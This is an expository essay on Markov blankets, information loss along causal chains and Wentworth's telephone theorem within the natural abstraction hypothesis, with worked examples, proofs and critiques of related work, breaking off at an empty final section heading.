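# Markov blankets and information at a distance in the natural abstraction hypothesis

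## Causal graphs, information, and the two research programmes

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about why different minds arrive at similar concepts. According to the hypothesis, most of the detail in any part of the world has no predictable effect far away, a small summary covers the detail that does, and people and machines tend to build their concepts on the same summaries. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has developed the hypothesis since about 2020. His main argument relies on Markov blankets, a term from the study of causal graphs for sets of variables that screen off one part of a system from the rest. The neuroscientist Karl Friston also relies on them in his free energy principle and in active inference, the theory of perception and action that grew out of it.

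### Causal graphs

The nodes of a causal graph are variables, and its arrows show which variables directly influence which. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. For example, suppose the staff of a cafeteria put out a wet-floor sign when it rains or when someone spills tea. The sign makes people take a detour, and rain also makes people carry umbrellas. This graph has five variables and four arrows: rain → sign, tea → sign, sign → detour, and rain → umbrellas.

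A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values that the variables can take. The graph breaks it into small pieces, because each variable needs only its own probabilities given its parents, the variables whose arrows point straight at it:

p(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

For the cafeteria, the factorisation is p(rain) p(tea) p(sign | rain, tea) p(detour | sign) p(umbrellas | rain). If every variable is yes or no, the full table takes 31 separate numbers and the factorised version takes 10, entirely because of the missing arrows.

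Missing arrows also imply conditional independence. Variables A and C are conditionally independent given B when p(a, c | b) = p(a | b) p(c | b). B then screens off A from C, meaning that someone who already knows B learns nothing more about A by finding out C. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, a critical study of active inference by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, uses a network containing the same five-variable pattern to show the three ways a middle variable can connect two others.

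In a chain, the middle variable links the other two, and knowing its value blocks the dependence between them. Rain makes detours more likely, but only through the sign, so someone who can see the sign gains nothing further from the weather report when guessing where people will walk.

A common cause works the same way. Umbrellas and wet-floor signs tend to appear on the same days, although neither affects the other. If someone already knows whether it is raining, seeing umbrellas gives them no further information about whether the signs are out.

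In the remaining pattern, two arrows meet at a common effect, called a collider. This pattern behaves in the opposite way, because observing the collider can make its independent causes dependent. The tutorial *Conditional Independence and d-Separation* explains this with the same rain and tea, where the wet-floor sign is the collider. Without the sign, knowing whether it rained doesn't help predict whether someone dropped a cup. Suppose that it rains on one day in five, that tea gets spilled on one day in ten, and that the staff put the sign out exactly when at least one of these happens. Seeing the sign raises the probability of rain from 20% to about 71%. Learning that nobody spilled any tea then raises it to 100%, while learning that somebody did drops it back to 20%.

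Seeing a consequence of the collider has a similar effect. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) states that a collider blocks a path by default, but stops blocking it once the observer conditions on the collider or anything downstream of it. Seeing people detour around a patch of floor is therefore enough to link the rain to the tea. This makes it harder to choose a set of variables that shields one part of a graph from another, since adding a variable to the set can open a path as well as close one.

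### Information, and how a chain loses it

Dependence comes in degrees, and information theory measures them. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −∑ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X when Z is already known. It is zero exactly when Z screens off X from Y.

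The effect of conditioning on a collider can be measured in bits. Xie's *Lecture 4*, from a course on information theory, uses the example of two independent fair coins, each scored 0 or 1, and their sum. The mutual information between the coins is zero, but it is half a bit given the sum. Half the time the sum is 0 or 2, which determines both coins, so neither coin provides any further information about the other. The other half of the time the sum is 1, and either coin then reveals the other.

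A Markov chain is a sequence of variables in which each one screens off those before it from those after it. For three variables, X → Y → Z, the distribution factorises as p(x) p(y|x) p(z|y). The data processing inequality says that Z can never hold more information about X than Y does. The proof takes two lines. Add up the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X, once starting with Y and once starting with Z. The two totals must agree:

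I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The second term on the left is zero because Y screens off X from Z. Since I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Later links therefore cannot recover information about the source that an earlier link has lost.

Suppose a chain passes on one fair bit, and each link flips it with probability 10%. The first copy holds about 0.53 bits of information about the original, the second about 0.32, and the tenth less than 0.01, with the amount approaching zero as the chain grows. The data processing inequality rules out gains in information along a chain but doesn't determine how much is lost, and a chain of perfect copies loses none. As Xie notes, the two sides of the inequality are equal when I(X;Y|Z) = 0, meaning that Z keeps all the information Y had about X.

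That can happen even when Z is far smaller than Y. A sufficient statistic is a summary of a variable that keeps all of its information about a chosen target. For example, if someone tosses a bent coin 100 times to estimate its bias, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, but the number of heads, which has only 101 possible values, contains as much information about the bias as the whole sequence. Given that number, every ordering of the heads and tails is equally likely whatever the bias, so the order adds no information about it. A minimal sufficient statistic is a function of every other sufficient statistic, so it compresses the data as far as possible while remaining sufficient. Sufficiency is relative to a target, and someone who wants to know whether the coin-tosser's technique changed halfway through needs the order.

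### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In Wentworth's hypothesis the target is the rest of the world, or at least the distant part of it. A gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms. To predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, an engineer needs one number from all that motion, the gear's rotation angle. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, uses this example and splits the hypothesis into three claims:

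- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information that is relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds, natural or artificial, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

He treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and hopes to settle much of the question of convergence by proving theorems. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) addresses a version of that mathematical problem, asking when one agent's internal variables must be a function of another's if both agents make the same predictions. The practical motive is that anyone who wants an AI system to respect human values needs some way to match its concepts with human ones, since people care about trees, cars and other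 people, and hardly at all about quantum states.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of the programme, divide the hypothesis differently. They separate the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions. Either could be true without the other. They also point out that even if little information travels far, minds need not converge on the same concepts. One system might track the gear's speed, another its temperature, and none will track the thermal motion of a single chosen atom. But a system could also track a weighted mixture of speed and temperature, and varying the weights gives an endless, continuous range of summaries. Convergence therefore requires the further claim that minds settle on speed and temperature and mostly ignore the mixtures.

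Chan, Lang and Jenner use the example of a mouse running from a cat to explain, on Wentworth's behalf, why minds with different goals should track the same quantities. The cat's position and direction have lasting effects, but noise soon drowns out the effects of each hair's movement, so the mouse could not use those even if it tried. An animal with different goals would face the same cat and the same noise, so the same information would be available to it.

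### The picture of 2020

The idea of distance entered with Wentworth (2020), in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. An astronomer predicting the path of the sun treats other stars as points, because at that range only a star's total mass and centre of mass matter. A driver planning a trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles can ignore the details of the first city's streets when choosing a route through the second, apart from the choice of highway and the likely hour of arrival. The post turns such cases into a definition. Choose which variables count as near a variable X, and call the rest far. A summary f(X) is good enough if it predicts the far variables as well as X itself does:

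P(far variables | f(X)) = P(far variables | X)

The summary f(X) is a sufficient statistic of X for whatever is far away, after averaging over everything nearby. Wentworth adds a stricter version for planning, in which f(X) must also be enough to predict the effects of intervening on X.

This definition leaves the meaning of "near" open, so it can be based on distance in space or time, or on a Markov blanket in a graph. It also does not guarantee that the summary is small, since X itself always satisfies the equation. The claim that a much smaller f exists is empirical, and it can fail in engineered systems. A commenter on *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gave the example of row hammer, a fault in computer memory where repeated access to one row of cells disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows and flips their bits. The programmer's summary of the memory, a table of ones and zeros,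 leaves out the charge disturbances that cause these flips.

A month later Wentworth sketched a reason to expect small summaries. He considered a large network in which a few observable variables sit far apart, like two transistors at opposite ends of a chip or two small patches of pixels in opposite corners of a photograph, and interact only through many layers of hidden variables. He suspected that as the number of layers grows, all systems in some large class come to behave alike, because noise in the hidden layers destroys any information that exists only in the relationship between variables. For example, suppose Z records whether two fair coins differ. Both coins together determine Z, but one coin alone gives no information about it. Similarly, if Z records whether the number of heads among a hundred coins is odd, the other ninety-nine coins give no information about Z when one is unknown.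 Information about an earthquake in a field of sensors is much more robust to noise, because each sensor detects the earthquake on its own.

Wentworth proposed a measure of this relational information and argued that averaging over hidden variables can only reduce it, but this is not true in general. Suppose a hidden variable that copies Z is added to the two coins. When the copy is included, it determines Z by itself, so the relational information is zero by his measure. Averaging over the copy leaves only the relationship between the coins, and the measure rises to one bit. The claim may still hold for typical large, noisy systems, but it needs an argument about those systems.

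He also ran what he called a quick test with 1,000 variables. Each was the sum of fresh random noise and a weighted mix of earlier variables, and any two had a 5% chance of being connected. Among 100 variables picked at random, one shared component accounted for about 98.9% of the correlation. As he raised the connection strength in further runs, the system jumped from near-independence to near-perfect correlation. This fits his expectation that information ends up either purely local or present everywhere. But every weight in the test was positive, and positive weights tend to make variables rise and fall together whether or not the general idea is right.

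Wentworth uses Markov blankets to make this picture more precise. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he describes the world as one big causal graph with blankets nested inside one another, so that going far away means passing through more and more of them. He had already argued in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) that only perfectly conserved information survives passing through many blankets.

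### The free energy principle, and the question of a shared idea

Friston's free energy principle starts from the question of how living things maintain themselves in a changing world. Under the principle, an observer can describe a system with a suitable Markov blanket as inferring the state of its surroundings. In Bruineberg and colleagues' account, such a system must keep its variational free energy low. Let y be what the system senses, x the hidden state of the world, and q(x) the system's current guess about x. Free energy is the gap between q(x) and the best possible guess, p(x|y), plus the surprise of the observation, −ln p(y). Active inference treats perception as improving the guess, and action as changing the world so that observations better match what the system expects. Since about 2012, Friston and his colleagues have also used a Markov blanket to mark the boundary between a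 system and its environment, with sensory and active states between the internal and external states.

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the term "Markov blanket" already covers two different things within this one field. "Pearl blankets", named after Judea Pearl, who introduced the concept, are features of a statistical model that a scientist finds useful. "Friston blankets" are boundaries that are supposed to exist in the world. Wentworth draws many blankets, one around another, and asks what information gets through them all, whereas researchers in Friston's programme typically draw one around a thing and ask what the thing is doing. Yet Wentworth also wants to know what separates an agent from its environment, and on AXRP he calls that boundary an abstraction boundary. Would a result about one kind of blanket tell us something about the other, or are the two programmes using the same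 tool for unrelated jobs?

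## What a Markov blanket is in a causal graph

In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a Markov blanket of a variable T as a set M of other variables such that, given M, T is independent of all the remaining variables. *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (Liu and Liu, 2018) extends this definition from a single variable to a set of variables.

In a causal graph, one such set consists of T's parents, its children, and its children's other parents, or co-parents. The co-parents are included because of colliders, even though they may have nothing else to do with T beyond affecting the same things. In the cafeteria, the child of the spilled tea is the wet-floor sign, and the sign's other parent is the rain, so the tea's blanket is {sign, rain}. The sign alone isn't enough, because someone who has seen it can still learn more about the spill by finding out whether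 it rained. Once they know about both the sign and the rain, umbrellas and detours provide no further information about the spill.

Markov blankets save more computation in larger graphs. Bruineberg and colleagues draw a network of 18 hidden variables and two observed ones, in which one hidden variable has two parents, two children and two co-parents. A standard approximation method would estimate that variable by averaging over the 17 other hidden variables, but using the blanket, it only has to average over those six.

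### Any blanket, and the smallest one

The definition doesn't require M to be small. All the variables other than T form a blanket of T, because no variables are left over. Adding leftover variables to a blanket gives another blanket, because if T is independent of all the leftovers taken together given M, learning some of them can't make T depend on the others. This holds even in graphs with colliders, where learning one more variable can make two independent variables dependent.

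A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket that would no longer be a blanket if any variable were removed. Bruineberg and colleagues reserve the term "Markov blanket" for this minimal set. Wentworth uses the term for non-minimal blankets too, and his argument doesn't require them to be minimal.

A variable can have more than one boundary. Suppose a slightly unreliable thermometer shows its reading on two displays, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, with no rounding. Either display screens off the room's temperature from the other, so each display alone is a boundary of the temperature. Liu and Liu show that a variable has more than one boundary only when two sets of variables carry interchangeable information about a third, as the displays do here. If every combination of values has positive probability, the boundary is unique. The parents, children and co-parents are the unique boundary when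 the distribution is faithful to the graph, meaning that it contains no independences beyond those the graph implies. Exact copies like the two displays matter for Wentworth because his telephone theorem is about quantities that come to have the same value in successive blankets.

Pearl's blanket shields T from the rest of the system, which is often more than is needed. *Two generalizations of Markov blankets* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2019) defines a blanket relative to a chosen set of variables, as the smallest part of that set that screens off T from the rest of it. For example, if T is spilled tea and the chosen set contains only the sign and the detour, the sign is enough, and the rain can be left out.

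### Wentworth's cuts

Wentworth starts from a cut through the graph instead of a variable. The cut divides the nodes into two sides, and some arrows cross it in either direction. He treats each arrow as a channel that carries a message, the parent's value, from parent to child. The values on the crossing arrows make up the blanket.

Pearl's blanket is a set of nodes around a target, while a cut passes between nodes and has no target. To see how the two match up, take the cafeteria without the umbrellas, and call the tea A, the rain B, the sign C and the detour D:

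A → C, B → C, C → D

Pearl's blanket of A is {B, C}. A cut around A and C leaves B and D outside. Two arrows cross this cut. B → C carries the value of B in, and C → D carries the value of C out. The cut's blanket is therefore also {B, C}, and it screens off A from D.

The line has to go around the variable and its children. If it goes around A alone, only A → C crosses it, and the blanket is A itself. The blanket also has to consist of the parents on the crossing arrows. When the line goes around A and C, the children on the two crossing arrows are C and D, and knowing those would leave A and B dependent, because C is a collider.

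The two definitions don't match exactly. If D were missing from the graph, only B → C would cross the line around A and C, so the cut's blanket would be {B}, and C would be inside the line with A instead of shielding it. Wentworth describes the arrows that cross such a line as carrying the values of parents, children and co-parents. That is right as long as every child has at least one arrow leading out of the group, for instance to an outside record of its value.

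The general claim is that the values on the crossing arrows always screen off the two sides from each other. Its proof uses d-separation, the standard rule for reading independences off a graph, which extends the behaviour of chains, common causes and colliders to paths of any length. Dechter (2024), in *Reasoning with Graphical Models*, treats each variable along a path as a valve. Knowing a variable closes its valve, except at a collider, where knowing it opens the valve. One closed valve blocks a path, and two sets of variables are independent if every path between them has a closed valve. The proof then takes three steps:

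1. Call the two sides S and U, and let M be the set of parents of all the crossing arrows. Pick any x in S and any y in U, neither of them in M.
2. A path from x to y must change sides somewhere, so it includes a crossing arrow. Let p be that arrow's parent. Since p is in M, it is neither x nor y, and must lie somewhere between them on the path.
3. The crossing arrow points away from p. At a collider both arrows point inwards, so p isn't a collider on this path, and knowing p closes its valve.

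Every path between the two sides therefore has a closed valve, and M screens off the rest of S from the rest of U.

This proof works for any directed graph without cycles, provided the joint distribution factorises along it, whether or not the arrows stand for causes. Causes matter when predicting the effect of an intervention, such as hiding the sign.

### The closed box

Wentworth's main physical example is a box that someone closes at one time and opens later. The air in the box affects the walls and the walls affect the air, which looks like a cycle, and causal graphs don't allow cycles. The usual remedy is to give each variable a separate node for every moment. The graph for the box then has one node for each small patch of space at each moment, with arrows from every patch to itself and its immediate neighbours one moment later. The inside of the box, from closing to opening, is a block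 of nodes in space and time.

Arrows cross the surface of this block in three places. Some enter at the start, carrying the contents of the box as it closes, and some leave at the end, carrying the contents as it opens. The rest pass through the walls in both directions throughout the period. The blanket is therefore the state of the walls over the whole period, plus the contents at closing and at opening. Wentworth describes these two sets of contents as walls along the time dimension.

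The blanket needs all three. If someone puts a cup of hot tea in the box at noon and takes it out at one, the tea's temperature at half past twelve depends on how recently the kettle was boiled, which affects the contents at closing, and on whether the box stood next to a radiator, which affects the walls. It is also related, through the contents at opening, to whether the drinker complained at one o'clock that the tea was cold. Given all three, nothing else that happened in the kitchen helps to work out the temperature at half past twelve.

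The blanket is still very large. If the box is 100 patches wide in each direction and stays closed for 100 moments, the block has 100 million nodes. About 14 million values cross its surface, and they screen off the 93 million or so inside. The blanket gets smaller relative to the block as the box gets larger, because a surface grows more slowly than a volume. But 14 million numbers are too many for a concept, so blankets alone don't provide the small summaries that the natural abstraction hypothesis needs.

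### Nested blankets form a Markov chain

If the box is in a room, the room in a building, and the building in a city, then each boundary is a cut with all the earlier ones inside it. *Natural Abstractions* describes this as a sequence of growing Markov blankets, and explains that they form a Markov chain because information from the first blanket has to pass through every blanket in between to reach a later one.

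The proof about cuts shows that the blankets of successive cuts, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, form a Markov chain. Most of the variables in blankets before Mₙ lie inside the nth cut, and most of those in later blankets lie outside it. The possible exceptions are parents of long arrows, which cross several cuts at once. For example, an arrow from far outside might lead into the innermost region. That arrow also crosses the nth cut, so its parent belongs to Mₙ. The same is true of long arrows leading outwards. So apart from variables in Mₙ itself, the earlier blankets are all inside the cut and the later ones are all outside it. Mₙ therefore screens off the earlier blankets from the later ones, as a Markov chain requires.

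The four-variable cafeteria shows this. Cuts around A, then around A and C, then around A, B and C have the blankets {A}, {B, C} and {C}, respectively. With the probabilities given earlier for rain and spills, the first blanket holds about 0.47 bits of information about whether someone spilled tea, the second about 0.38 and the third about 0.21. By the data processing inequality, the amount can't rise from one blanket to the next. The telephone theorem describes what is left after very many blankets.

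If the cuts aren't nested, their blankets may not form a Markov chain. Suppose four variables form a chain of noisy copies, and the cuts are taken out of order, after the first variable, then the third, then the second. Each cut still has a blanket, but the third variable doesn't screen off the first from the second, so the blankets in this order are not a Markov chain. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, the appendix to *Natural Abstractions*, quotes what it considers Wentworth's most precise statement of the telephone theorem, which begins with "a sequence of Markov blankets forming a Markov chain". Nested cuts meet that condition automatically, but blankets chosen in some other way have to be checked.

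Starlight seems to conflict with the idea that information passes through many Markov blankets on its way to somewhere distant. One of Wentworth's readers pointed out that information can travel a huge distance in a single hop, as when someone looks up and sees a star. If someone looks today at a century-old photograph of a star ten light-years away, the information has covered ten light-years and 110 years in two hops.

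Wentworth replied that the light does pass through many layers. It crosses light-years of nearly empty space, and something could absorb or dim it at any point. The photograph has to survive each year, and could fade or burn in any of them. The journey feels like one hop because each step preserves the information almost perfectly, and in much the same form. His reply seems right, and the argument about long arrows supports it. Even if the graph has a single arrow from the star to the eye, every cut between the two includes the star's value in its blanket, so the chain of blankets still holds. But the example also shows that passing through many blankets doesn't by itself destroy information. Information is lost because the steps are noisy, and the steps between a star and an eye have unusually little noise.

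### Is the idea trivial?

Another reader asked whether the notion had any content, since any line through the graph gives a blanket. The arrows stand for direct effects, so saying that the two sides are independent given everything on the crossing arrows seems to say only that they are independent except where one affects the other.

Wentworth mostly agreed. He answered that the substantive claim is that a *particular* set of variables is a blanket between two others, because this amounts to a complete list of the channels through which they interact. Such a list can be wrong. Scientists usually don't have the graph, so they can't read the blanket off it. They can run experiments to test whether a proposed set screens off one thing from another, and use the results to work out what the graph looks like. On his account, this is much of what scientists do when they try to make an experiment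 reproducible. They look for a set of conditions that, once fixed, make the result independent of what happens elsewhere. If a chemist controls the temperature, the pressure and the purity of the ingredients, and the reaction still goes differently on humid days, the list was missing a channel. Row hammer, the memory fault described earlier, revealed a channel between neighbouring rows of a chip that had been missing from the list.

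This answers the objection, but it makes the theorem's usefulness depend entirely on the graph. Suppose a graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, each pointing from an earlier variable to a later one. Every cut still has a blanket, but every variable on the side opposite the last variable has an arrow to it. The blanket therefore includes that entire side and screens off nothing, so the theorem is true of this graph but useless. Cuts are informative only when most of the possible arrows are missing. The interesting premise is therefore Wentworth's expectation that this holds in the physical world because physical laws are local, with each region directly affecting only its neighbours.

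### Blankets without a graph

Pearl's original definition of a Markov blanket uses only conditional independence, so it also applies to a probability distribution with no graph. M can then be any quantity that makes one part of the system conditionally independent of another, including a quantity that is calculated from many variables and isn't itself a node.

The bent coin from earlier is an example. Its natural graph has an arrow from the coin's bias to each of the 100 tosses. The number of heads screens off the bias from the full sequence of tosses, so it works as a blanket between them, but you can't find it by cutting this graph because it isn't one of the nodes. This wider sense matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because the summaries Wentworth wants, such as the rotation angle of a gear, are functions of huge numbers of variables.

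A graph can serve as what Dechter calls an independence map of a distribution, meaning that every separation in the graph is an independence in the distribution, although the reverse may fail. A blanket read off the graph therefore still holds if the probabilities change but the arrows don't, for example if it rains four days in five instead of one. Independences that don't correspond to a separation in the graph can disappear when the probabilities change even slightly. Suppose Z records whether two fair coins differ. There is an arrow from the first coin to Z, yet the first coin and Z are independent. If the second coin is slightly biased, they become dependent.

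The same distribution can also have more than one graph. Dechter notes that one can build an independence map from any ordering of the variables. In the four-variable cafeteria, the order sign, tea, rain, detour gives a graph with arrows from the sign to each of the other three variables and from the tea to the rain. The arrows out of the sign are implausible as causes, but the graph represents exactly the same probabilities. If a cut separates the tea and the rain from the sign and the detour, the arrows crossing it carry the tea and the rain in the original graph but only the sign in the new one. Both sets are blankets, but which one the cut produces depends on the graph. In practice, as Dechter says, people usually choose a variable's parents by asking what directly influences it, and that choice determines the graph.

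Giving up the graph means losing the direction of its arrows. Because each arrow that crosses a cut has a direction, the cut separates what comes in from what goes out. Dividing a blanket into sensory and active states requires some such distinction, and conditional independence alone doesn't provide one because it is symmetric. But a cut always runs through the same nodes, which is awkward for an agent that moves, while a quantity like "the temperature at the surface of the skin" can follow the skin wherever it goes.

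## The telephone theorem: what survives a long chain of blankets

In the party game Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and little of the original remains by the end. A player who can't tell whether they heard "dish" or "fish" still has most of the information about the word, but after many such players the word is usually lost completely. The length of the message might survive, because people pass that on fairly reliably. *The Telephone Theorem* treats the whole world as a game of this kind, with nested blankets as the messages.

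Wentworth concludes that, over a long enough chain, any information that the later steps don't preserve almost perfectly disappears. He also concludes that a step can preserve information perfectly only through a deterministic constraint, an equation f(A) = g(B) that two variables satisfy with probability 1. In the game, the constraint would be that every message is exactly as long as the one before. The theorem is true, but the post's heading "Information Not Perfectly Conserved Is Completely Lost" overstates it, as one of Wentworth's own examples shows.

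### The statement in full

Chan, Lang and Jenner give a precise version in *Natural Abstractions*. Let M₀ be the source, and let M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … be any Markov chain whose variables are either discrete or have probability densities. Then there are functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on with two properties:

- Each fₙ(Mₙ) is a sufficient statistic for the source, meaning that P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)).
- The sequence f₁(M₁), f₂(M₂), … converges in probability to some random variable f∞. However small a gap one chooses, the probability that fₙ(Mₙ) differs from f∞ by more than that gap goes to zero.

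They use fₙ(Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ), the posterior distribution over the source given the nth message. This is a random variable whose values are probability distributions. For example, if the source is a fair bit and each link flips it with probability 10%, someone who receives a 1 at the fifth link should be about 66% confident that the source was 1, and someone who receives a 0 should be about 34% confident. So f₅(M₅) has two possible values, one for each message.

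The posterior is automatically sufficient, because anyone who knows it can predict the source as well as someone who knows the whole message. It is also minimal, because every other sufficient statistic determines it. Proving the theorem therefore only requires showing that the posteriors converge.

A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* summarized the theorem, uncharitably by their own account, as half tautology and half the observation that nobody can keep losing information forever. That is a fair description of the proof, which is short and uses nothing about physics. But the proof does settle what a surviving quantity has to look like, which the 2020 version of the hypothesis left open.

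### The proof

By the data processing inequality, the mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises as n grows. It also can't fall below zero. A sequence that never rises and has a floor must settle to a limit, so the information does too, provided that it was finite to start with. (A real number copied with no error at all would carry infinitely many bits.)

Now pick a small number ε. From some link onwards, the information is within ε of its limit, so the loss between any two later links is less than ε, however far apart they are. Because Mₙ screens off the source from everything after it, that loss equals a conditional mutual information:

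I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊ₖ) = I(M₀;Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ) < ε

The right-hand quantity measures how much someone who has the later message would learn about the source from the earlier one. Before seeing the earlier message, their posterior is P(M₀ | Mₙ₊ₖ). Afterwards it is P(M₀ | Mₙ), since the later message adds nothing to the earlier one. What they learn is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions. This is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, D(p‖q) = ∑ p log₂(p/q), and it is zero only when they are identical. So the information lost between two links is exactly the average divergence between their posteriors:

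I(M₀;Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ) = E[ D( P(M₀ | Mₙ) ‖ P(M₀ | Mₙ₊ₖ) ) ]

If the loss is small, the posteriors must be close, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between them. For example, if only a hundredth of a bit is still to be lost, conditioning on one later link rather than another changes the probability of any statement about the source by at most 0.06 on average.

The posteriors converge because the bound holds for any k, however many steps apart the links are. If the proof only compared neighbouring links, the posteriors could keep changing in ever smaller steps without settling, just as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit.

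Because Mₙ screens off the source from all later messages, the posterior given Mₙ is also the posterior given Mₙ and everything after it. As n grows, an observer who sees only these messages has less and less evidence. The resulting sequence of probabilities is a backwards martingale, so it converges with probability 1, even if the information is infinite. The limit f∞ is the posterior of an observer who sees only the infinitely distant part of the chain.

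### Links that lose nothing

The appendix to Wentworth's post handles the simpler case in which a link preserves the information exactly. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* goes through that case for variables with finitely many values, and proves that three conditions are equivalent:

- Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ have the same mutual information with the source.
- Whenever a pair of values (mₙ, mₙ₊₁) has positive probability, the posteriors P(M₀ | mₙ) and P(M₀ | mₙ₊₁) are equal.
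- There are functions f and g such that f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and each function is a sufficient statistic for the source.

Suppose the information is the same at both links. Then the conditional mutual information in the proof above is zero, so each message screens off the source from the other. The joint distribution therefore factorises in two ways:

P(M₀ | Mₙ) P(Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) P(Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁)

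Dividing by P(Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) leaves equal posteriors for every pair of messages that can occur together. This equality is a deterministic constraint, with the two posteriors as f and g. Conversely, suppose that f(Mₙ) and g(Mₙ₊₁) are always equal and both are sufficient. Either message determines their common value, which in turn determines the posterior, so both messages give the same posterior and the same information.

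Without the requirement that f and g be sufficient, any link would qualify, because two constant functions always agree. Even a nontrivial constraint may carry the wrong information. If the fifth player coughs and every later player imitates the cough, it lasts forever but doesn't help anyone guess the first player's word.

Wentworth adds that the outputs of f and g can be relabelled, as long as both get the same new labels. For example, the length of the first message in letters can replace a distribution over all possible first messages if it identifies the same distribution. The functions can also change from link to link. If every player reverses a yes-or-no answer, neighbouring messages always differ, but anyone who knows their place in the line can recover the original.

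### Two bits

Suppose the source is two independent fair bits. Each link copies the first bit exactly and flips the second with probability 0.1. After n links, the second bit matches its original value with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2.

| Links | Information about the exact bit | Information about the noisy bit | Total, in bits | Chance the noisy bit is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.53 | 90% |
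| 5 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 66% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 55% |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The total mutual information settles at one bit. In the limit, the posterior assigns probability 1 to the exact bit's true value and 1/2 to each value of the noisy bit, so it depends only on the exact bit. The deterministic constraint is that the exact bit has the same value in Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁. The slogan is correct in this example, since the exact bit is preserved perfectly and all information about the noisy bit is lost.

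Even so, the full posteriors at neighbouring links are never exactly equal, though the difference between them shrinks towards zero along the chain. At the tenth link, the better guess about the noisy bit has a 55.4% chance of being right, and at the eleventh, 54.3%.

The theorem doesn't establish how quickly information disappears. On AXRP, interviewer Daniel Filan pointed out that nested spheres can be packed closely or loosely, so the number of spheres doesn't measure distance. Wentworth agreed and said that the theorem is about limits and defines only what "far away" means.

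The rate at which information is lost depends on how noisy the links are. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) covers contraction coefficients, which measure the largest fraction of a difference between inputs that can get through a noisy link. One of them, Dobrushin's coefficient, measures how far apart the outputs are for the two inputs whose outputs are easiest to tell apart. It is an upper bound on all the others, including the one for information. For a bit that flips 10% of the time, Dobrushin's coefficient is 0.8 and the coefficient for information is 0.64. If no link in a chain has a coefficient above 0.8, at most a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the source's information remains after n links, and this fraction approaches zero as the chain gets longer.

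But information can take many links to disappear. If each link flips a bit with a probability of one in a million, about 0.99 bits remain after a thousand links, and about 0.01 after a million. The theorem gives the same result for this chain as for the one with 10% noise, even though the noisier chain has almost no information left after a thousand links.

### The gas and the toaster

Wentworth's main physical example is a box of gas. The blankets are snapshots of every molecule's state at successive moments, so the chain runs through time. The molecules' chaotic collisions quickly amplify tiny quantum uncertainties until they affect every molecule's path. A late snapshot therefore contains almost no information about where any particular molecule started. It does contain information about the initial energy, number of molecules and volume, because these are the same in every snapshot. Physicists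 already describe a gas by these three quantities, or equivalently by its temperature, density and pressure. If someone discovered another constraint on the molecules' motion, Wentworth would add it to the list.

This example needs two assumptions. First, the noise has to be real. If the molecules followed exact, reversible laws, each snapshot would determine the one before it. The theorem would still hold, but the surviving quantity would be the complete state of the gas. Second, the box has to be perfectly sealed, rigid and insulated. A real box leaks heat, so after a week in a kitchen, the energy of the gas depends more on the kitchen's temperature than on the gas's initial temperature. Momentum doesn't survive even in an ideal box, because the molecules constantly exchange it with the walls.

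In the toaster example, someone tries to find a toaster's temperature by measuring the air some distance away, and the blankets are the successive layers of air in between. Each layer is cooler than the one before, but Wentworth points out that this predictable cooling isn't noise. Anyone who knows how quickly the air cools can work backwards from the reading, using an fₙ that changes from layer to layer. Only unpredictable effects, such as small air currents, destroy information.

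Predictable cooling still makes the noise more harmful. Suppose the air's excess temperature halves from each layer to the next, and currents add an independent random error of about 0.1°C at each layer. Estimating the toaster's temperature from a distant reading then requires doubling the reading once per layer, which doubles the errors too. After three layers, the estimate is off by about 0.9°C. After ten, it is off by about 118°C, which makes it nearly useless. So in this simple model, a hand held over the slot can easily feel the toaster's heat, but information about its temperature doesn't survive to the limit.

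The information that survives can also depend on the direction of the chain. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth answered that one can draw the blankets along either beam, and that a different quantity survives along each. In most other directions, neither signal survives.

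### Constraints that hold only in the limit

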